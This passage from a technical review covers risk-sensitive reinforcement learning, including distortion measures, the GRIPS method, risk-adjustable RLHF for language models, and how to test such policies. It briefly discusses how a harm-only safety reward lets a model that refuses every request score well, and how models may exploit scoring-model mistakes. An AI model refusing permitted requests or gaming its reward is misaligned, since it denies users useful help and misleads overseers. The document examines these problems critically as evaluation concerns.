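Choi and colleagues trained a second navigation policy with this measure. With narrow sensors, it had 0.48 to 0.68 collisions per run and returns of 507 to 515, both better than the CVaR policy's. With sparse sensors, it had about 0.2 collisions per run at every setting and mostly lower returns than the CVaR policy. Moving the setting c from −0.5 to −2 had little effect, reducing collisions from 0.68 to 0.50 with narrow sensors and from 0.23 to 0.21 with sparse ones. The power law was thus a good choice for a single level of caution with narrow sensors, but it gave the operator less control than CVaR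 did over the range tested.

The Wang measure, which comes from insurance pricing, uses

$$\psi(u)=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(u)+c\big)$$

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve to the left of a point. Negative settings shift every level towards the bad outcomes, and positive settings shift it towards the good ones, so one number runs from cautious to risk-seeking. If the return follows a bell curve with mean Q and variance V, the result is simply Q + c√V. At c = −1.5, this is as cautious as CVaR at α of about 0.17.

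The CPW measure (cumulative probability weighting) comes from research on how people judge gambles:

$$\psi(u)=\frac{u^{c}}{\big(u^{c}+(1-u)^{c}\big)^{1/c}},\qquad 0<c<1$$

The formula originally changed cumulative probabilities and gave extreme outcomes more weight, much as people overrate the chances of disasters and jackpots. Yoo and colleagues write it as a function of quantile levels, which has the opposite effect. At c = 0.7, their version moves level 0.01 up to about 0.04 and level 0.99 down to about 0.95, so extreme outcomes on both sides lose weight.

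The table applies these measures to policy A, whose plain average is 4.

| Measure | Value of A |
|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | −2 |
| Power law, c = −2 | −6.3 |
| Wang, c = −1.5 | −25.2 |
| Wang, c = 1.5 | 9.8 |
| CPW, c = 0.7, applied to quantile levels | 7.4 |
| CPW, c = 0.7, applied to cumulative probabilities | −0.1 |

The last two rows use the same formula and setting, but one makes A look better than its average and the other makes it look worse. The direction of the Wang measure's setting is also easy to confuse. Schneider and colleagues apply the measure to cumulative probabilities, which reverses its sign, so positive settings are the cautious ones in their method. But their list of results on the real robot labels the cautious setting −1.5. Anyone who reuses such a system should first check which way the setting works.

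### From cautious to bold on four legs

The Wang measure lets an operator make a policy bold as well as cautious. Schneider and colleagues used it to train a single policy for their four-legged robot on settings from −1.5 to 1.5. Settings outside that range gave more extreme but still stable behaviour.

They then steered the robot by remote control through a simulated obstacle course. The direct route had steep stairs with 25-centimetre steps, a 55-centimetre-high barrier and an 85-centimetre drop into a pit. At a cautious setting, the robot walked slowly and got down the stairs on every attempt, but it did not attempt the barrier or the pit. At a risk-seeking setting, it attempted all three obstacles. It usually got over the barrier, but it fell on most attempts at the stairs and often crashed in the pit.

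No single setting was best for the whole course. An operator could use a cautious setting on the stairs and switch to a bold one at the barrier. A CVaR input between 0 and 1 allows nothing bolder than the plain average, so it could not provide the bold setting for the barrier. The real-robot trials described earlier are partly consistent with these results, since the robot climbed the lower step most often at its boldest setting.

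Risk-seeking settings usually lower the average return. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained an agent to maximize the average of its best runs in a grid world, which raised its best returns but lowered its overall average. The robot's average return likewise tended to rise as its setting became more cautious. Schneider and colleagues suggest that risk-seeking policies keep trying actions that offer high rewards but often fail. That can explain why the risk-seeking settings did badly, but not why cautious settings beat the neutral one, where the policy is trained to maximize the average directly. The neutral policy may have learned less well, or the difference may be chance, since each method had only one training run.

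### One policy for any weighting curve

A policy trained for one family of risk measures can't switch to another. A bank might want CVaR for one decision and the median for the next, and no single setting of the measures above gives both. GRIPS, a method from Yoo and colleagues, therefore takes the whole weighting curve as input.

The method builds on weighted value-at-risk:

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,w(u)\,du$$

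where w(u) is the weight on the u-quantile, never negative and averaging 1. CVaR is the case where w is 1/α up to α and 0 beyond it. A curve concentrated at 0.5 gives the median, and one that starts at 0.1 ignores the worst tenth of runs.

The policy network needs this curve as a short list of numbers, and training needs a supply of varied curves. A separate "risk proposal network" does both jobs:

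1. An encoder takes sample points from a curve and compresses them into a short code, together with the average quantile level that the curve emphasizes.
2. A decoder turns the code back into a curve, and training reduces the difference between this curve and the original.
3. A third network, the discriminator, learns to tell the encoder's codes from evenly distributed random numbers, and the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. Afterwards, random numbers can serve as codes for new curves.

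The average level is 0.5 for a neutral curve and α/2 for CVaR. Yoo and colleagues cap this average during training because very optimistic curves can make learning unstable. Otherwise, training works as in RC-DSAC, but with random codes instead of random risk levels. At deployment, the user supplies a curve, and the encoder converts it into the code that the policy takes as input.

The main technical difficulty is crossing quantiles. The 0.4-quantile cannot be lower than the 0.3-quantile, but a neural network that estimates each one separately may predict a lower value for it. The decoder has the same problem because it represents a weighting curve by its quantiles. In the tests without a correction for crossing, many points on the reconstructed curves were out of order, and the randomly generated curves were useless.

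The repair makes crossing impossible because the decoder passes the quantile level through a chain of functions that always increase. The first converts the level into a position on a bell curve. Several layers then multiply by a positive number, add a shift and change the slope at zero while keeping it positive. A final function brings the result back between 0 and 1. The code determines the multipliers and shifts, so different codes still produce different curves. Yoo and colleagues prove that curves built from straight segments can approximate any weighting as closely as desired. They use the same construction in the critic.

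The repair was tested on a one-step problem with actions between −1 and 1. The action −1 always returned −1, while higher actions had better averages but worse lower tails, so the best action differed for the worst case, CVaR at α = 0.5 and the plain average. The repair reduced errors for all three. Without it, the policy did reasonably well only for the plain average. This makes sense because the average of all the quantiles doesn't depend on their order, while an average over the lowest half does.

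### Results against specialists

Yoo and colleagues scored each policy on the risk measure it was meant to maximize, which Choi and colleagues did not do. They compared GRIPS with RC-DSAC and with IQN-based specialists, each trained and tested on a single measure.

| Task | GRIPS relative to specialists |
|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot | about 24% worse |
| Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker | about 53% better |
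| Stock trading, lower volatility | 4% to 54% better |
| Stock trading, higher volatility | 7% worse to 47% better, leaving out one measure |
| Driving a simulated car by camera | 16% to 54% better |

The fourth row leaves out CVaR at α = 0.5, where the specialist's score was an outlier and GRIPS did better. These are good results for a policy trained on such a wide range of measures. But RC-DSAC had about the same loss on HalfCheetah and the same gain on Walker2d. The gain on Walker2d therefore came from training on varied settings, and the wider range of curves added little. GRIPS is worth its extra complexity mainly when users need measures from different families.

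In the driving test, RC-DSAC and the specialists had very similar scores but very different collision rates, even when both were optimizing the same risk measure. The reward was for staying on the route, so a user who cared about collisions would have needed to check collision rates as well as scores.

### Do varied settings help exploration?

Yoo and colleagues attribute the gains to exploration, because random settings give a policy more varied runs to learn from than a specialist gets. They rank their three simulated robots by how much exploration matters for each, with HalfCheetah lowest, a one-legged hopper in the middle and Walker2d highest. The results on HalfCheetah and Walker2d fit this ranking.

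The evidence is indirect because the study did not measure how widely the policies explored. The two tasks also pose very different risks, since Walker2d can fall over and end its run early, while HalfCheetah's runs always last the full time.

In navigation experiments that allow a partial test, Choi and colleagues trained one version of RC-DSAC with stored risk settings and another with new settings at each update. Both versions collected data under random settings, so both had the supposed exploration benefit. The table averages results over the settings that the specialists also covered.

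| Method | Narrow: collisions | Narrow: return | Sparse: collisions | Sparse: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.91 | 425 | 0.68 | 493 |
| Stored settings | 0.95 | 450 | 0.44 | 498 |
| New settings at each update | 0.64 | 470 | 0.26 | 488 |

With narrow sensors, varied data alone raised the return somewhat but did not reduce collisions. Collisions fell only when the method also used each recorded step to train for other settings. With sparse sensors, both changes helped. Exploration may explain part of the advantage, but sharing data between settings seems at least as important. GRIPS shares data in the same way, which could also explain its gains.

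Moderate caution does not always narrow what a policy experiences. In six simulated safety tasks in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, 2022), policies trained with a fixed, moderately pessimistic weighting explored better than risk-neutral ones. Without cost limits, they also had lower costs and higher rewards.

A direct test would be to train specialists on the data a risk-conditioned policy collected. If they matched that policy's performance, the varied data would explain its advantage. If they still did worse, the advantage would more likely come from what one network learns by handling many settings at once.

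## Training a language model with an adjustable risk level

Liu and colleagues trained language models that take the risk level α as an input and score almost as well as models trained separately for each level. But on two of their three tasks, a single model trained only at α = 0.1 did nearly as well at every level. The researchers also did not measure helpfulness, which is a main reason for wanting less caution. Some of the published figures contradict each other, so the results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

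### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. In the terms used so far, the state is the prompt plus the text written up to that point, the action is the next token, and a run is one complete answer. Developers commonly train such models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three stages:

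1. They fine-tune the model on examples of good text.
2. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). A lead of one point means that people should prefer that answer about 73% of the time.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving away from the model of stage 1.

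The return of an answer is therefore

$$G(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the stage 1 model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary RLHF maximizes the average of G, so many harmless answers can make up for a few terrible ones.

### A specialist for one risk level

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) changed the third stage to optimise CVaR at a fixed α. The model answers batches of prompts, and at first the algorithm trains on every answer, so that the model also learns from successes. The algorithm then reduces the share of each batch it uses at a constant rate, keeping the answers with the lowest returns, until only the worst fraction α remains.

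In one test, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative openings, the average sentiment score was −2.61 before training, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse RLHF. In two tests on toxic text, risk-averse RLHF showed smaller but more consistent gains over ordinary RLHF.

Some of the text got worse. Perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to a sample of good text, rose from 44.3 with ordinary RLHF to 47.4. A poor continuation could also get a high score. Given a review that called a film awful and its plot stupid, the risk-averse model went on to praise the acting as "fantastic".

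Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2, which makes the model more cautious, raised the average score over all prompts from 1.57 to 1.76. In control tasks, more caution usually lowers the average return somewhat, but here the only drawback was higher perplexity, which the reward does not include.

### The adjustable objective

Liu and colleagues draw a new α for each prompt during training and maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x,Y;\alpha)\big)\big],\qquad Y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,\alpha)$$

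The earlier method, by Chaudhary and colleagues, uses the worst answers in a batch, most of which will come from difficult prompts. The newer objective instead uses the worst fraction α of answers to each prompt and averages the resulting CVaRs over all prompts. Good answers to harmless questions can therefore offset very bad answers to one dangerous question, even at a low α.

To calculate CVaR, the method uses the threshold formula from the discussion of static CVaR. A small network predicts the threshold η(x, α) from the prompt and the risk level. Each answer then gets the training score

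$$u=\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\max(\eta-G,\,0)$$

If η is 5, an answer with a return of 4 scores −5 at α = 0.1 but 3 at α = 0.5. Every answer with a return above 5 scores exactly 5, so training has no reason to prefer an excellent answer to one that just clears the threshold. Each update goes as follows:

1. Draw eight prompts and a risk level for each.
2. Generate 32 answers to each prompt at its level.
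3. Compute each answer's return G, the predicted threshold and the score u.
4. Raise the threshold if fewer than a fraction α of the answers fall at or below it, and lower it if more do. It settles at the α-quantile.
5. Make answers with high scores more likely and answers with low scores less likely, with a correction because the penalty in G depends on the model itself.

At α = 0.1, only about three of the 32 answers lie in the tail, but the rest also contribute to the update. The older method wastes most of its samples at low α. This is a familiar drawback of CVaR training, and *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) also treats it as a central difficulty.

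The reversal of plans described earlier is not a concern here, because the score arrives only when the answer is complete and the model's input always includes everything it has written so far. The threshold can therefore stay fixed for the whole answer.

### Why α could matter less for a language model

A cautious car has to allow for other drivers, whose behaviour it can't control. For a language model answering a given prompt, the only source of chance is its own choice of tokens. This weakens the theoretical case for an adjustable α. For each prompt, ordinary RLHF has a known best solution:

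$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the formula for G gives β ln Z(x) for every answer, because a better score comes with an exactly matching penalty. The return has no spread, so its CVaR equals its average at every α. No policy has a higher average than this one, and no policy's CVaR can exceed its own average. The same policy is therefore the best at α = 0.1 and at α = 1, and a perfectly trained model with unlimited capacity could ignore the risk level.

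Real models fall short of this ideal, and α can affect which shortcomings training corrects first. When α is low, training focuses more on eliminating bad answers. That may be useful, but it differs from choosing between a fast and a slow lane, where the best policy itself depends on α.

### Three ways to supply the risk level

The simplest way to give the model a risk level is to put it in the prompt. Liu and colleagues added a short instruction with the value of α and an explanation that lower values mean stricter safety.

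Their other two methods freeze the original model and add small adjustable corrections to some of its layers. Where a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, the new layer computes

$$Wh+2\sum_{k=1}^{5}m_k(\alpha)\,B_kA_kh$$

Each product BₖAₖ is a correction built from two narrow matrices, which together have far fewer parameters than W. A small network converts α into five weights mₖ that sum to 1, so each risk level gets its own blend of the same five corrections. The matrices Bₖ start at zero, so training begins from the original model's behaviour.

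One version corrects only the output layer, which scores every possible next token, and the other corrects the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. Both did better than the prompt method, and the attention version was slightly ahead. The table shows their costs relative to a specialist for Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, open models with about 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters.

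| Where α enters | 70M: extra parameters | 70M: extra training time | 2.8B: extra parameters | 2.8B: extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0 | 8% | 0 | 4% |
| Output layer | 2.9% | 15% | 0.08% | 8% |
| Attention layers | 1.05% | 8% | 0.7% | 25% |

The attention version adds little training time on the small model but a quarter on the larger one. The output-layer version might be the better choice for the larger model, since it performed only slightly worse. Either version still takes much less compute than training five specialists.

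The version with only one correction serves as a control, because the correction's weight is always 1 and α has no effect on the model's behaviour. It scored 7.34 on the safety task at α = 0.2 and 8.68 at α = 0.8, compared with 8.54 and 9.19 for the version with five corrections. The risk input seems to help a model that trains on mixed risk levels, although the single-correction version also had only a fifth as many trainable parameters. Sixteen corrections improved the average by just 0.4%, and 32 made it slightly worse.

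Liu and colleagues also tried blending the outputs of the two specialists nearest to the desired level, which gave 7.20 at α = 0.2. Blending works badly when both specialists are unlikely to give the desired answer. Suppose one gives probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 to a very cautious, a balanced and an unsafe answer, and the other swaps the first and last probabilities. If each answer is a single token, blending the specialists' token scores equally gives the balanced answer a probability of only about 5%.

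### Levels between the trained ones

The study trained on α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested on 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Its theory limits how far the model's CVaR can fall below the best achievable value at any level within the trained range:

$$\text{shortfall}\le\varepsilon+2Lh$$

Here ε is the largest shortfall at the trained levels, h is the largest gap between neighbouring trained levels, and L limits how quickly CVaR can change with α. The proof starts from the nearest trained level, where the shortfall is at most ε. Between that level and the desired one, the best achievable CVaR and the model's CVaR can each change by at most Lh.

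With the values used in the experiments, this limit is too loose to be useful. L is at least R/0.1, where R is the range of possible returns and 0.1 is the lowest trained level. With h = 0.2, the second term is at least 2 × (R/0.1) × 0.2 = 4R, but no shortfall can exceed R. Reducing that term to a tenth of R would take at least 161 evenly spaced training levels. ε is also unknown, because the convergence proof shows only that training approaches a point where small changes bring no improvement.

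The experimental results were better than the bound suggests. Leaving out risk levels 0.3 and 0.7 doubled the largest gap between levels to 0.4, which the paper misprints as 0.3, but lowered the safety scores by at most 0.05. Leaving out 0.7 and 0.9 lowered the safety score at α = 0.8 from 9.19 to 9.01, so covering the whole range mattered more than spacing the levels closely.

### One adjustable model against one cautious specialist

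The three tasks were to continue film reviews positively, to continue internet text without toxicity, and to respond safely to requests from 19 categories of harm. Separate scoring models supplied the rewards, which were the probability of positive sentiment for the first task, the negative of the probability of toxicity for the second, and the negative of a harmfulness cost for the third. For each test prompt, Liu and colleagues generated 64 answers and averaged the scores of the worst fraction α. They trained every model five times, using Chaudhary and colleagues' method for the specialists. The table shows the results for Pythia-70M.

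| Task and policy | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: adjustable model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| Safety: a specialist for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| Safety: one specialist, α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Sentiment: adjustable model | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Sentiment: a specialist for each level | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
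| Sentiment: one specialist, α = 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Toxicity: adjustable model | −0.105 | −0.096 | −0.090 | −0.083 |
| Toxicity: a specialist for each level | −0.104 | −0.094 | −0.091 | −0.079 |
| Toxicity: one specialist, α = 0.1 | −0.105 | −0.098 | −0.092 | −0.086 |

The adjustable model comes very close to the specialists for each risk level, as the paper claims. On safety, however, it beats the single specialist trained at α = 0.1 by at most 0.06, while scores vary by about 0.2 between training runs. Its advantage on toxicity is also negligible. An operator who cared only about these two scores could train one fixed model at α = 0.1 instead of an adjustable one.

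The evidence for adjustability is stronger on the sentiment task, but the gain of 0.11 at α = 0.8 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.14. The standard error is this large because scores on the task vary by 0.20 to 0.26 between runs and each model has five runs.

Specialists trained at high levels did much worse on the safety task. The specialist for α = 0.9 scored 5.57 at α = 0.2, and even at α = 0.8 it scored 8.74, compared with 9.14 for the α = 0.1 specialist. In these results, training for more caution improved scores at every level, roughly as one would expect if the same policy were ideal at all levels.

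The risk input does change the model's behaviour. The safety score for the worst fifth of answers fell from 8.55 at α = 0.16 to 6.12 at α = 0.46. At α = 0.46, the model averaged 8.74 over its worst 46% of answers, which is the level that setting is supposed to optimize. The specialist for α = 0.1 averages 8.68 over its worst 40%, and its average over the worst 46% can't be lower than that. The 0.46 setting therefore scores 2.4 points lower than the specialist on the worst fifth and at most 0.06 points higher on the worst 46%.

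### Contradictions in the published figures

Some of the specialists' scores can't be correct as described. On the sentiment task, the specialist for α = 0.9 scores 0.69 at α = 0.6, which is the average over its worst 39 of 64 answers. At α = 0.8 it scores 0.89, the average over its worst 52. The 13 additional answers would therefore have to average (52 × 0.89 − 39 × 0.69)/13 = 1.49. Each answer's score is a probability and can't exceed 1, so either the figures or the description of the test must be wrong.

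The results for Pythia-2.8B have a different problem. For the original model, the same model with a risk instruction, and all five specialists, every safety score is exactly 0.05 higher than for Pythia-70M, every sentiment score exactly 0.01 higher, and every toxicity score exactly 0.005 higher. This pattern covers 84 numbers. Separately trained models, one 40 times the size of the other, would not normally differ by constant amounts.

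Before the new training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored −2.70 on the safety task at α = 0.2, barely above Pythia-70M's −2.83. This is surprising because Llama's developer, unlike Pythia's, had already trained its model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

Liu and colleagues report that the adjustable versions of both larger models matched the specialists. With Pythia-2.8B, for example, the adjustable model had a safety score of 8.61 at α = 0.2, and the specialist had 8.57. Given the constant differences, these results add little independent support. Rerunning the team's published code could show which figures can be reproduced.

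### Safety scores and helpfulness

The scoring models that supplied the training rewards also produced the test scores, so a model could do well by exploiting their mistakes. As a partial check, Liu and colleagues had another language model, Gemma-4-31B, rate the safety of answers from the Pythia-70M versions. At α = 0.2 on the safety task, the specialist for that level won 56.4% of its comparisons with the adjustable model. The best of the five specialists from the training levels, the one for 0.1, won 41.5%. This is the study's best evidence that adjustability improves safety, and it suggests a larger benefit than the reward scores do. On the other two tasks, the best stored specialist won between 48% and 51%.

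The team acknowledges that reward models are imperfect substitutes for human judgment and that training against them may bring only superficial improvements. It suggests asking people to score several answers to each prompt and then averaging the worst scores. It leaves open how a developer should choose α for a particular use.

More importantly, no test measured helpfulness. The safety reward counts only harm, so a model that refused every request could score well at every risk level.

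The paper's sample answers don't show a gain in usefulness either. When a user asked how to poison their boss, the model refused at all four settings. At α = 0.2 it suggested getting legal advice or talking to the boss. At α = 0.8 it said any attempt should have professional supervision, and the reward fell from 4.53 to −2.29.

Other methods address this trade-off more directly. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the whole distribution of harmfulness scores with that of a reference model, and reports fewer safety problems while keeping helpfulness competitive. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and filters its tokens as it generates them. A single threshold directly controls one form of excessive caution by limiting the probability of interfering with an answer that would have been safe anyway.

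Instructions in the prompt may also be worth testing again. The risk instruction alone raised Pythia-70M's safety score at α = 0.2 from −2.83 to only 0.98, but a model that small follows instructions poorly. *Beyond Static Alignment* (2026) describes systems that change their safety behaviour in response to written rules, without retraining, and others that learn to switch modes when a special token appears in the prompt.

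## Testing whether the risk level does what it says

Anyone deciding whether to accept a risk-conditioned policy should first check that each setting does better than the other settings when all are scored at its own risk level. None of the driving, navigation or language-model studies reports that comparison in full. The tester also needs to compare the policy with specialist policies, do enough runs to support any claim about rare accidents, and test the policy at risk levels it wasn't trained on and in changed conditions.

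### Score every setting at every level

The tester runs the policy at several input risk levels and records the return of every run. The runs from one input level are enough to compute CVaR at every evaluation level, so comparing all the pairs takes no more runs than scoring each input level once. If the input works, the policy scores best at each evaluation level when its input is set to that level.

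The table shows three made-up cases. Cautious behaviour always returns 3. Moderate behaviour returns 6 in 90% of runs and 1 in the rest. Bold behaviour returns 10 in 80% of runs and −10 in the rest.

| Case | Input level | Scored at α = 0.1 | Scored at α = 0.5 | Scored at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.1 | **3** | 3 | 3 |
| Working | 0.5 | 1 | **5** | 5.5 |
| Working | 1 | −10 | 2 | **6** |
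| Dead | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Dead | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Dead | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Reversed | 0.1 | −10 | 2 | **6** |
| Reversed | 0.5 | 1 | **5** | 5.5 |
| Reversed | 1 | **3** | 3 | 3 |

The dead setting produces moderate behaviour whatever the input. Its matched scores of 1, 5 and 5.5 still rise with α, as the working setting's 3, 5 and 6 do, because a larger α brings better runs into the average for any policy. Before its new training, Liu and colleagues' Pythia-70M model had no risk input, but its safety score still rose from −2.83 at α = 0.2 to −2.38 at α = 0.8. The only way to show that the input has an effect is to compare scores down a column, where the input changes and the α used for scoring stays fixed.

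Identical rows can also mean that the task needs only one kind of behaviour. If specialists trained at risk levels 0.1 and 1 also score alike in every column, the risk input isn't the problem and a fixed policy would be enough.

Sometimes the best scores are in the right order but off the diagonal, for instance when input 0.3 scores best in the column for 0.1. The control is then useful but mislabelled, and the tester can relabel it from the table and confirm the new labels on fresh runs. Disturbances can also change which input scores best. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, guaranteed performance under falsified observations first rose and then fell as training became more cautious, even when the score was a plain average. The tester should therefore make the first table under training conditions and a separate one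 for each kind of disturbance.

Liu and colleagues varied the input risk level and always scored the worst fifth of answers. On all three tasks, the score peaked at an input of 0.16, close to the correct 0.2. In a denser test of 16 levels, they reported scores only where the input matched the level used for scoring.

Choi and colleagues did not report CVaR, but it can be roughly estimated from their averages and standard deviations. With narrow sensors, the return had a mean of 404 and a standard deviation of 186 at input 0.25, compared with 451 and 125 at input 0.5. If returns followed a bell curve, the CVaR at α = 0.25 would be about 167 for the first setting and 292 for the second, so the more cautious setting would do worse on the measure it is meant to maximize. The sparse-sensor figures suggest the same. However, a bell curve is a crude assumption. Training also discounted rewards by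 0.99 per step, so it mostly counted the next hundred steps or so, while the published returns are evidently undiscounted totals over as many as 1,000 steps. The individual returns would settle whether the cautious setting does worse.

### Compare with specialists level by level

A policy with an adjustable risk level can respond correctly to the setting and still do worse at every level than separate policies would. To check this, the tester trains a separate policy at each of a few levels, with the same algorithm and tuning effort, and reports the difference in CVaR at each level. If each separate policy gets as many runs as the adjustable policy had in total, the difference shows how much performance is lost by sharing one network. For a buyer with a fixed training budget, the tester should also report the difference when the separate policies split that total between them.

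An average over levels can hide a failure. With narrow sensors, the adjustable policy of Choi and colleagues earned on average 45 points more than the specialists. That average covers four settings:

| Setting | Adjustable policy | Specialist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 404 | 432 | −28 |
| CVaR, α = 0.75 | 452 | 300 | +152 |
| Power law, c = −1 | 515 | 499 | +15 |
| Power law, c = −2 | 509 | 469 | +40 |

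Most of the advantage comes from the specialist for α = 0.75. Without it, the average falls to 9 points. That specialist also earned far less than plain SAC's 477, so its training may have gone wrong. Training each specialist several times would have shown whether that happened.

Liu and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison at the trained levels. They compared the adjustable model with two sets of specialists, one trained with the older method and the other with their own algorithm, applied separately at each level. The adjustable model scored slightly below both.

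If the best possible trade-off is known, the tester can compare the policy with that instead of with specialists. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares each setting of a risk weight with the highest average return available at the same variance. The learned policies fell short by 0.42, 0.38 and 0.41 points at three settings, or 4% to 6%. But the plans that were best by this standard did worse in their bad runs. At the most cautious setting, the learned policy's 0.1-quantile of return was 2.42, against −2.49 for the best plan of nearly equal variance. The tester should therefore calculate the gap using the measure the operator cares about.

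### How many runs are enough

The estimate of CVaR at level α from N runs is the average of the lowest αN returns. With 500 runs and α = 0.05, that is an average over only 25 runs.

A formula in *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead adds up every return at or below the estimated quantile and divides the sum by αN (in the notation used here). When many returns equal that quantile, the sum can include more than αN returns. For policy A at α = 0.2, the formula gives 4/0.2 = 20 instead of −20, although the best return A can earn is 10.

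An approximate standard error for the estimate is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s^2+(1-\alpha)(q-C)^2}{\alpha N}}$$

where C is the estimated CVaR, q is the estimated α-quantile and s is the standard deviation of the returns in the tail. The term with q − C allows for uncertainty about where the tail begins. Suppose the worst 25 of 500 runs average −20 with a standard deviation of 15, and the quantile is 0. The standard error is 4.9, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −30 to −10. Using the tail's standard deviation alone would give −26 to −14, which is too narrow.

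This interval can't account for a kind of disaster that never came up. If one happens in a thousandth of runs, a test of 500 runs will miss it about 61% of the time. A stricter bound uses the lowest possible return, z_min. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can stray, to get a bound of this kind for the entropic risk measure. For CVaR, the same inequality and the threshold formula give, with 95% confidence,

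$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha\ \ge\ b-\frac{1}{\alpha}\left[m+(b-z_{\min})\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2N}}\right]$$

where b is any threshold chosen before the test and m is the average shortfall below b. With b = 0, a lowest return of −50, α = 0.05 and 500 runs, the square-root term alone lowers the bound by 55 points, which makes it useless. Cutting that to 5 points takes about 60,000 runs, which is possible in a fast simulator but not on a real robot.

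Accident rates are simpler to test. If n independent runs produce no accident, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate p is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly 3/n. Tang and colleagues used 100 runs for each condition, so even zero collisions would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. For a single setting, supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a collision, or about 4,700 if the test plan allows one. Supporting the same claim for ten settings at once takes about 5,300 collision-free runs at each.

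All of this assumes independent runs, but Choi and colleagues' 500 runs came from only 50 environments. If one doorway traps the robot every time, ten failures there are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. The tester can allow for this by drawing 50 environments at random with replacement, keeping all the runs from each one drawn, and recomputing CVaR. Repeating this a thousand times and taking the middle 95% of the results gives a fairer interval.

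Someone deciding whether to accept one finished network needs many runs of that network and can ignore other training runs. To support a claim about the training method, an evaluator needs to train several networks with different seeds (the random numbers that determine a network's starting weights and early experience) and count each network as a single data point.

With five training runs per model, Liu and colleagues' results give a 95% interval of about −0.3 to +0.2 for the adjustable model's safety score minus the specialists' at α = 0.2. This rules out a large loss from sharing one network, but not a small one. Generating more answers from the same ten models would hardly narrow the interval. If a developer trains several networks and keeps the best, the final test needs fresh runs, because the best score in the first test was probably partly luck.

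### Levels between and beyond those trained on

A risk level that wasn't used in training is worth offering only if it does at least as well as the nearest trained levels when all of them are scored at the untrained level. If training used 0.3 and 0.5 and the operator wants 0.4, the tester runs the policy with each of the three inputs and scores all the results at 0.4. If the 0.3 input scores best, the operator should use it.

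Sudden jumps between neighbouring levels are worth checking. In the dense test by Liu and colleagues, the matched safety score rose by 0.62 between α = 0.22 and 0.78, then by 1.44 between 0.78 and 0.86. Either the model's behaviour changed abruptly between those last two levels or some figures are wrong. Scoring the other inputs at 0.86 would help show which.

Driving and navigation policies trained on random risk levels from the whole range don't have these gaps. Low levels are still rare in training, so they need the most test runs.

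Software should reject any input outside the tested range, because a network produces an action for any number it receives. This is especially important with the cosine encoding that Choi and colleagues used, which gives α = 5 the same values as α = 1, so an operator who types 5 to mean 5% would get the least cautious setting.

### Changed conditions and refusal

Tests in changed conditions should record whether each run ended in completion, an accident or neither. In one set of 100 trials with denser traffic, Tang and colleagues' car had one collision and completed 7 merges at α = 0.02. At α = 0.6 it had 2 collisions and completed 78 merges, also in 100 trials. The more cautious setting, α = 0.02, had fewer collisions per trial but more per completed merge (one for every 7, compared with one for every 39). A single collision is too little evidence to call α = 0.02 more dangerous per merge.

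It also helps to add a row to the cross-evaluation for a policy that does nothing or, for a language model, one that refuses every request. If this row has the best score in a column, the reward favours refusal at that level, and the developer has to change the reward or withdraw the level.

### Accepting, restricting or rejecting the policy

The result need not be all or nothing, since a policy can be sound at some levels and unusable at others. A tester could proceed as follows:

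1. Before testing, write down the levels and conditions the operator will need, the highest acceptable accident rate, the lowest acceptable completion rate and the largest acceptable gap to a specialist.
2. Freeze the network and use the same starting situations at every level, so that no setting benefits from easier starts.
3. Fill in the cross-evaluation table. Reject a reversed control, or correct its labels and start again. Judge a dead one as a fixed policy.
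4. Withdraw any level that clearly loses to another input in its own column, falls too far behind its specialist, or misses the accident or completion limit in any condition.
5. Accept the levels that remain, block all others in software, and repeat the tests after any retraining.

None of the published studies took a policy through all five steps. Yoo and colleagues compared their policy with specialists on each measure but published only matched scores. The table compares the other three studies.

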